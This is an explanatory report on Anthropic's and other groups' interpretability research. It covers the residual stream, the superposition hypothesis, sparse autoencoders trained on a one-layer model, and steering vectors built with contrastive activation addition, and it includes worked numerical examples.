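# Sparse Autoencoders, Steering Vectors and Circuit Tracing in Anthropic's Interpretability Research

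## Activations, directions and neurons with several meanings (work up to 2022)

Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and circuit tracing are three methods for studying, and sometimes altering, what happens inside a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal numbers into parts that people can name. Steering vectors shift those numbers in a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour. Circuit tracing maps how the parts combine to produce an output. Anthropic developed circuit tracing and scaled up sparse autoencoders. Other groups worked on sparse autoencoders at the same time, and steering vectors began largely outside the company.

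Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and circuit tracing all belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations of a neural network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Developers train a language model instead of writing its algorithm by hand. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of them, until it predicts text well. The weights come with no documentation, so developers keep finding abilities and faults in a model years after they trained it.

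### One prompt through a transformer

Claude and GPT are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the correct next word is "Seattle". Its experiments mainly used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Needle" becomes two tokens, "Need" and "le", in the diagrams of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, the embedding. From then on it keeps one running list per token position and updates it layer by layer. This running list is the residual stream, and the numbers that the model computes at a given layer and position are an activation. In symbols,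 the stream $h$ at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ the contribution of the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron").

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At the position of "downtown", a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. This is how information about the Space Needle can reach the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

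The MLP layer processes each position separately, through a set of neurons. Each neuron uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result scales a fixed output vector, and the layer adds the scaled vector to the stream. So a neuron is roughly a pattern detector with a vector attached, a view that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

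Layers only add to the residual stream, so it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (a dimension is one number in the list). Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions have already written to it, and about as many have yet to read from it.

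### Concepts as directions

A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point on a plane. A list of several thousand numbers is an arrow in a space with too many dimensions to picture, but the same arithmetic applies. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model encodes a concept as a direction in this space, and that the concept's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction.

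The dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, measures this extent. Suppose a model had only two dimensions and the direction for "positive sentiment" were $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, an arrow of length 1. The activation $x = (3, 1)$ then has sentiment $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. Adding $2u$ to it gives $(4.2, 2.6)$, whose sentiment is 4.6, which is 2 higher. Subtracting $2.6u$ from $x$ instead gives $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose sentiment is 0. Adding a perpendicular arrow such as $(0.8, -0.6)$ to $x$ changes both coordinates but leaves the sentiment at 2.6. Sentiment here is a weighted sum of both coordinates, so neither one represents it alone.

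The best-known evidence that networks represent concepts as directions comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) add an argument based on network architecture. A neuron first takes the dot product of its inputs and its weights, so it can detect a concept in one step if the concept is a direction, but generally can't if the encoding is more complicated. The paper uses the word "feature" for concepts represented as directions, though it says that the researchers aren't confident in any definition of the term. In this report, a feature is a direction that researchers interpret as representing one concept, and that interpretation may be wrong.

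### Reading a direction and changing it

To find a direction for sentiment, a researcher can collect activations from positive and negative sentences and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A linear probe separates the two groups with a flat boundary, and the candidate direction is perpendicular to that boundary. The researcher then checks the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

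A powerful enough probe may reach high accuracy by learning the task itself rather than by revealing what the model encodes, so some researchers also train probes on randomised labels as a baseline. Even when a probe does detect information the model encodes, it establishes only a correlation. Ferrando and colleagues stress that the information may be present in the activation without the model using it for its prediction.

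Causal evidence requires changing an activation, running the rest of the model and observing the effect on the output. In activation patching, the researcher takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into the run on another. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of copying an MLP output from the run on "Paris is in" into the run on "Rome is in", which changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". The swap can also be confined to one direction. In the two-dimensional example, a second activation, $(-1, 2)$, has a sentiment value of 1.0. Giving $(3, 1)$ that value changes it to $(2.04, -0.28)$ and leaves the part perpendicular to the sentiment direction unchanged.

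Meng and colleagues used interventions to trace the Space Needle fact. They ran the model once normally and once with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, which obscured what the sentence was about. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring a single internal state to its clean value. If the right answer returns, that state carries information needed for the prediction. In one run from *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise alone lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

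Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("le" in this prompt), recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP contributions accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They hypothesize that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the Space Needle once its name is complete, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the final position.

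This is much better evidence than a probe could give, but it has weaknesses. Noise can push activations outside the model's normal range, and later components sometimes compensate for an earlier change. Tests of MLP layers also locate an effect only roughly, because they usually restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in the 0.923 example).

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The neuron is the obvious unit to intervene on. There is no reason to expect the residual stream's individual coordinates to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. But an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. Researchers have found such features in image classifiers, where some neurons detect curves,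 for example.

Such clean neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. They are of little use as units of explanation because you can't tell from a neuron's activity alone which of its meanings applies. With the first neuron, for example, the text could be a citation or Korean, and switching the neuron off may disturb the processing of all four kinds of text.

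### The superposition hypothesis

One proposed explanation for why training produces neurons like this is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't each have a neuron. The idea predates Anthropic's work on it. Arora and colleagues had suggested that the embedding of an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its separate senses.

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Features whose directions are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other, so activating one also registers as a slight activation of the other.

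Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would accept this trade in a setting where they knew the features, having made them up. Their input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

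Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features that the experimenters declared important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

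Rarity matters because interference is most harmful when features are active at the same time. If two independent features are each present 5% of the time, both are present only 0.25% of the time, so representing a feature helps far more often than a collision does harm. When only one feature is active, the ReLU can completely remove negative interference.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case, which can be worked out by hand, has three equally important features with directions 120 degrees apart: $W_1 = (1, 0)$, $W_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $W_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The dot product of any two directions is $-0.5$. For simplicity, an active feature always has the value 1, and the offsets are zero.

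| Active features | Stored point $h$ | Read-outs before ReLU | Read-outs after ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The network reconstructs a feature perfectly when it is active alone. When two are active, it reconstructs each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the output is the same as when none are.

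The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 their own perpendicular axes and always guess the average for feature 3. If each feature is independently present with probability $p$, the triangle's expected error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$ and the alternative's is $p(1-p)$. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$, and the triangle's is smaller when features are rarer than that. At $p = 0.05$, the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is about 0.048, twelve times larger. At $p = 0.5$, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is only 0.25.

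The full toy model has varying values and trained offsets, so its break-even point may differ. But Elhage and colleagues also give the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features in superposition in two dimensions, with each feature taking up two thirds of a dimension. They then varied the importance of the third feature, comparing arrangements that either drop a feature or pair two in opposite directions, and found that the best arrangement changes abruptly.

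### From toy models to real ones

The results so far concern storing features in a space without neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 features. When the features were always present, each neuron responded to a single feature. As the features became rarer, polysemantic neurons appeared, and when each feature was present 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Some networks trained at intermediate frequencies had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as real networks do.

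In 2022, that resemblance was most of the evidence for superposition in real models, and it was indirect. The toy features were sparse and independent because the experimenters made them so, and nobody had a list of a real model's true features to check against. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it "very unclear" which results will generalise to real networks, and expresses the least confidence that the polygons will.

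Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition occurs either, since they can arise in other ways. A network could have no more features than dimensions, all perpendicular to each other but at an angle to the neurons, and every neuron would still mix several features. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss drops to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the ambiguous neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Superposition in real language models is still a hypothesis. It is plausible and has a demonstrated mechanism, but it was challenged again in 2026.

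If the superposition hypothesis is right, a list of a model's neurons is not a list of what it represents. This mattered to Elhage and colleagues for safety, because they wanted to be able to go through all of a model's features and rule out certain harmful computations. They saw two basic approaches, which could also be combined. Developers could train models without superposition, which they expected to make the models perform much worse. Or researchers could search an ordinary model's activations after training for more directions than there are dimensions, a problem known as dictionary learning. For a truly large model, they expected this to mean factorising a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens.

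## Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model (2023)

Anthropic's interpretability team tried both approaches. It hoped to learn from models without superposition, even if they performed badly, because it expected their neurons to be easy to interpret. The team even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

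The earlier example of one on-off neuron and four features shows why. The prediction loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, that probability is 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 otherwise, so the average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the probability is always 1/2, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

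Bricken and colleagues concluded that ordinary language-model training generally favours neurons with several meanings, and that no change of architecture will fully prevent this. A toy example and a series of failed attempts are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but they were enough for the team to stop trying to prevent such neurons.

### Dictionary learning

The other approach, dictionary learning, looks for a set of directions $d_i$, the dictionary, such that every activation $x$ is approximately a fixed offset plus a sum of a few of them:

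$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is. If the dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many combinations can add up to the same $x$. The method therefore also needs a condition from the superposition hypothesis, that only a few features should be active at once.

Classic algorithms search for a good sparse combination of features for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several but worried that these algorithms might be too powerful. Finding the sparsest combination exactly takes more computation than a language model can do inside a layer, so a strong algorithm might find features that the model can't access. They chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that computes all the feature activations in one step, using weighted sums and a ReLU, much as an MLP layer would. It also scales easily to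 billions of activations.

The first group to concentrate on SAEs as an answer to superposition was at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published in December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made artificial activations from sparse combinations of known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. An SAE trained only on the combinations recovered the directions almost completely. The result slightly surprised the researchers, because a network might have reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions. Recovery remained good with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true set of directions.

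Their results on a six-layer language model were much less clear. Sharkey later called them underwhelming and suspected that the SAEs had needed more training. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* mentions that other researchers, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, soon repeated the toy experiment. Bricken and colleagues credit the Conjecture group with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options.

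### The equations

For an activation $x$, Anthropic's SAE computes

$$\bar{x} = x - b_d, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e \bar{x} + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder $W_e$ has one row of weights per feature. It takes the dot product of each row with the shifted activation, adds that feature's bias from $b_e$, and passes the result through a ReLU. This gives the list $f$ of feature activations. Each column of the decoder $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, with length 1. The decoder adds up these directions in proportion to $f$ and puts the offset $b_d$ back, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise the average of

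$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations.

The reconstruction term keeps the SAE from switching every feature off, and the penalty discourages it from using many features at once to reconstruct activations. In Conjecture's toy experiments, SAEs with too small a penalty had low reconstruction error but missed the true directions, while too large a penalty switched the features off altogether. The acceptable values of $\lambda$ spanned roughly a factor of ten, but the researchers could identify them only because they knew the true directions, which nobody knows for a language model.

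The ReLU lets a feature be fully off, and a negative encoder bias acts as a threshold, so that slight interference from other features doesn't switch the feature on. Without the decoder bias $b_d$, Anthropic's SAEs failed on toy data that had a constant offset. The decoder directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise make them longer and the activations smaller, which would reduce the sparsity penalty without making the activations any sparser.

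### One activation by hand

The triangle's three directions in the toy model can serve as a dictionary, with $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose the encoder rows are the same three vectors and every encoder bias is $-0.2$, with $b_d = (1, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The activation is $x = (3, 1)$.

Subtracting $b_d$ leaves $(2, 0)$. Its dot products with the encoder rows are 2, −1 and −1, which become 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2 with the biases. After the ReLU, $f = (1.8, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns $1.8 \times (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2.8, 1)$. The squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, the penalty is $0.1 \times 1.8 = 0.18$, and the loss is 0.22. Other feature activations would have given other losses:

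| Feature activations $f$ | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (5, 3, 3) | (3, 1) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| (1.8, 0, 0) | (2.8, 1) | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (3, 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1.95, 0, 0) | (2.95, 1) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three activations by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. The activations (5, 3, 3) and (2, 0, 0) are therefore equally accurate, and only the penalty favors the second.

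The L1 penalty makes features sparse, but it also makes the active ones too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. For example, when the accurate value is 2, the loss can be lowest at 1.95. Sharkey pointed out this effect in a later comment on Conjecture's report. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's researchers attributed at least part of the gap between their SAEs and the original activations to shrinkage. Later SAE designs changed the penalty.

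### The experiment

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. Its residual stream had 128 dimensions and its MLP had 512 neurons. They then ran the model on 40 million passages and recorded the MLP activations at 250 tokens in each. They trained SAEs on about 8 billion of these activation vectors. The smallest dictionary had 512 features and the largest had 131,072, or 256 per neuron. The team studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

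Dead features, whose activation is zero on every input, were a persistent problem. Training no longer updates a dead feature's weights, so it stays dead and takes up a place in the dictionary without being used. To revive these features, the team used a procedure it calls resampling. Four times during the first 100,000 of a million training steps, the team looked for features that hadn't been active in the previous 12,500 steps. It gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly, and set its encoder weights low so that it would respond only weakly at first.

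Of the 4,096 features, 168 were dead, meaning that they were inactive on all 100 million test tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and made no obvious sense. The team left out both groups, so its ratings apply only to the remaining 3,636 features. In very wide dictionaries, most features were ultra-rare like these 292. Anthropic's 2024 update attributes such features to the L1 penalty, which probably suppressed them before they learned a useful direction.

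### Arabic script and DNA

A feature is more useful than a neuron if it is active only in one recognisable context, whenever that context occurs, and affects the model's predictions in a way that fits the context. To test this, the researchers needed to identify the context without using the SAE. Arabic script was convenient because its characters occupy known ranges of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters.

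Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. The weak activations on other text could mean that the SAE had found a direction slightly off the right one, but they matter less because a feature's effect on the output of a one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation.

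The feature also missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. The original feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the Unicode-based score across 40 million tokens.

When the researchers subtracted the feature's contribution from the MLP activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the feature at its highest observed value, the model wrote Arabic script after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10. The SAE trains only on activations, without information about their effect on the output, so these results are independent evidence that the model uses the feature's direction. No neuron was equivalent to the feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

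Another feature responded to DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Its correlation with a simple letter-based test was 0.8, and many of the disagreements were errors in the test, which rejected "TGG AGT", for example, because of the space. The feature was also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence begins, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

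Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features because the contexts were easy to define. The Hebrew feature had a correlation of only 0.55 with its test. The feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, had a correlation of 0.38, which they attribute mostly to a test that was too broad.

### Ratings by a person and by Claude

To test whether typical features were interpretable, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The samples ranged from weak to strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and he typically couldn't form a hypothesis about what a neuron represented. The difference is large, but it comes from a single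 rater who was also on the team.

Automated interpretability scoring applies the same idea to thousands of features. Researchers at OpenAI had introduced it for neurons earlier in 2023. In Anthropic's version, Claude 2 read passages marked with a feature's activations and wrote a short explanation. In a separate conversation, Claude received the explanation and predicted the feature's activations on new passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over about 540 tokens per feature. Features scored significantly higher than neurons.

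Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely. Its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A control experiment showed a weakness in the first kind of score, which measures how well a feature's activations can be predicted. The team shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed everything the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, such as "file", which made them trivial to explain and predict. Among features that responded to more than one token, the trained model's scored higher. The shuffled model's features scored at chance on predicting which tokens a feature promotes.

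So a high score for predicting activations is weak evidence of what a model has learned, since an SAE can pick up patterns in the text that even a random network preserves. The tests of effects on the output are much better evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) extended the comparison to several model sizes and layers and again found broadly similar quality scores for random and trained models. This result added to later doubts about whether SAE features are the right units.

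### How much of the layer the features explain

To estimate how much of the MLP's work the dictionary as a whole misses, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. With 4,096 features, the increase was 21% of the increase from removing the MLP's contribution entirely, which they described as recovering 79% of the loss. The dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

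These percentages probably overstate the autoencoder's performance. Removing an entire MLP damages a model badly, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison. The researchers mention informal experiments in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high figures. They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would require more features than the last. The measure also counts features that nobody can interpret.

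### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which they call feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three in the 4,096-feature dictionary, one responded mostly to letters and one to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text.

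The split between letters and digits reflects how text is divided into tokens. Consecutive digits merge into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another, and the model can rule out digits for the next token. The method found these distinctions without anyone looking for them, which counts in its favour.

Features for common words split too. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A general feature for "the" in mathematical writing raises the probability of words like "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

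It isn't clear whether the model itself makes such fine distinctions, because the L1 penalty would encourage the autoencoder to make them either way. Suppose "the" and "physics" have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, but a single feature pointing along their sum needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues accept that the penalty may make the features too specific, but think the model also makes some of these distinctions itself. If it represented "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add together the predictions for each, and a dedicated feature allows a sharper prediction than that sum.

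*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, grouped in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary gives a coarser summary of the same set. But it also considers that some features may form continuous families, in which case features could keep splitting indefinitely as the dictionary grows, and there would be no correct number of them. Either way, researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so it isn't a count of the concepts in the model.

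### Universality

To test whether features were accidents of one training run, the team trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, trained a separate SAE on it, and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation between the activations of matching features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matching neurons. The correlation was 0.91 for the Arabic feature and 0.92 for the DNA feature.

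Bricken and colleagues call this universality, but note that it is the most minimal kind because both models had the same architecture and training data. Some of the agreement could come from the data alone. Other results support a broader version of universality. Bricken and colleagues also found features for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals that resembled neurons in Anthropic's earlier models. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and could interpret a significant fraction of its features.

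Matching features don't always appear to have similar effects. Two features responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects across all the tokens they could promote were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, while their weak effects on thousands of other tokens were unrelated and probably made no difference.

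### The same method on deeper models

A few weeks earlier, a separate team had reached similar results on models with more layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two openly available models with 6 and 24 layers. Sharkey supervised the project. A member of the team writes in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups followed the lead of Conjecture's report and were pleasantly surprised to discover each other's work.

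Their SAE was simpler. It used the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, had no decoder bias, and didn't resample dead features. Training used far fewer activations, between 5 and 50 million, and took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

Cunningham and colleagues compared automated scores for their features with those for individual coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE features scored far higher than all of them. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the ICA directions, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The absolute scores were modest. The first five features in one dictionary, listed without selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

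Their causal test used sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with another name in place of "Bob" and copied the values of selected features from that run into the original one. They needed to copy fewer SAE features than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to those on the changed version. SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so sparsity seems to help isolate what the model uses for a task.

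The reconstructions lost a lot of information, however. When the team substituted them for the real activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely tokens and choosing among 40. On MLP layers, so many features were dead that there were sometimes fewer live features than neurons. As the team varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no point stood out as the natural one. The researchers take this as some evidence that there isn't a single correct way to break activations into features.

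### What a one-layer model could not show

Anthropic chose a one-layer model because it took little compute to train and was simple to analyse. The MLP's output goes almost directly to the token scores, so researchers can read off what a feature does. In a deeper model, they have to trace a middle-layer feature's effects on the output through many later layers. Bricken and colleagues admit that the simple structure may make features more likely to be directions, and so make their results less likely to generalise. The Pythia results reduce this worry, though they are weakest in the late layers.

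The model also has only one MLP layer, so its features can't connect to features in earlier or later MLP layers. The only chains the researchers found ran through the text. In a variable name like "ARRAY_MAX_VALUE", a feature active on capitals makes an underscore more likely, and a feature active on underscores makes capitals more likely. These loops describe how the model writes, but they aren't the multi-step computations inside a network that researchers most want to understand.

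The model was also very weak. It had an estimated 13 million parameters, according to the comparison of the two projects, and only about 200,000 of them were outside the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. Its features mostly concerned writing systems, file formats and words in particular contexts. Bricken and colleagues found a few narrow features for particular people and nothing clearly like the emotion neurons that others had reported in models trained on images and text. An SAE can't find abstract concepts in a model that hasn't learned them, so the experiment couldn't test whether the method would reveal concepts relevant to safety.

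The team also did not obtain a complete list of features, even for 512 neurons. Larger dictionaries kept turning up rarer features, and the team had no single measure of whether a dictionary was good. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons in a large model, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model. They still thought that much of the remaining problem was one of engineering and scale, and in 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

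## Steering vectors made from contrasting prompts (2023 to 2024)

Researchers can sometimes change a model's behaviour using a single direction in its activations, without a dictionary of its features. In 2023, several groups found such directions by comparing a model's activations on contrasting texts. They added the resulting vector, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model was generating text. This leaves the weights unchanged, and researchers can strengthen, reverse or remove the vector at any time.

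### Where the method came from

Researchers had already made faces in images smile by moving an image model's activations along a "smile" direction. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues steered a language model, but each vector needed a new optimisation. The 2023 methods mostly replaced this optimisation with subtraction, using the difference between the model's activations on contrasting prompts.

Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard steered models towards truthful answers in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues independently developed activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. A later version of their paper lists Anthropic as the affiliation of one of its seven authors, Monte MacDiarmid.

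Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. A later version of the paper lists three of its six authors, Nina Panickssery, Meg Tong and Evan Hubinger, as working at Anthropic. The paper studied Meta's Llama 2, not Claude.

Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They were at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, and none was at Anthropic. They divide the field into reading, which means locating a concept in the activations, and control, which means changing it. To read honesty, for example, they compare activations on a task that requires it with those on a reference task that doesn't. Their honesty methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

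Zou and colleagues present their approach as a top-down alternative to studying neurons and circuits. They argue that circuits can't fully explain neural networks, because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. This is some evidence for their view, but a network with several circuits doing the same job would also keep working.

### From paired prompts to a vector

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) has four steps:

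1. Collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the target behaviour and the other shows its opposite.
2. Make two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of each answer. Run the model on both and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the letter.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.
4. Multiply the average by a chosen strength and add it to the same layer at every position after the user's prompt, as the model writes.

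In symbols, with $a^+_j$ and $a^-_j$ for the two activations from question $j$, $N$ for the number of questions and $\alpha$ for the strength,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a^+_j - a^-_j\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The average difference equals the difference between the two averages. Here is the calculation for three questions and a model with only three dimensions:

| Question | Behaviour | Opposite | Difference |
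|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (3, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Mean | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |

The steering vector is $v = (2, 0, 1)$. If the activation during writing is $h = (1, 2, 0)$, adding $v$ with a strength of 1 changes it to $(3, 2, 1)$, and a strength of −1 changes it to $(-1, 2, -1)$. The second number stays the same because the differences in that position cancelled out. The dot product of the activation with $v$ rises from 2 to 7 with a strength of 1 and falls to −3 with a strength of −1.

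The two copies of a question differ by one letter, so subtracting their activations cancels most of the question's content. The letter that stands for the behaviour has to vary between questions, or the vector would capture the difference between "A" and "B".

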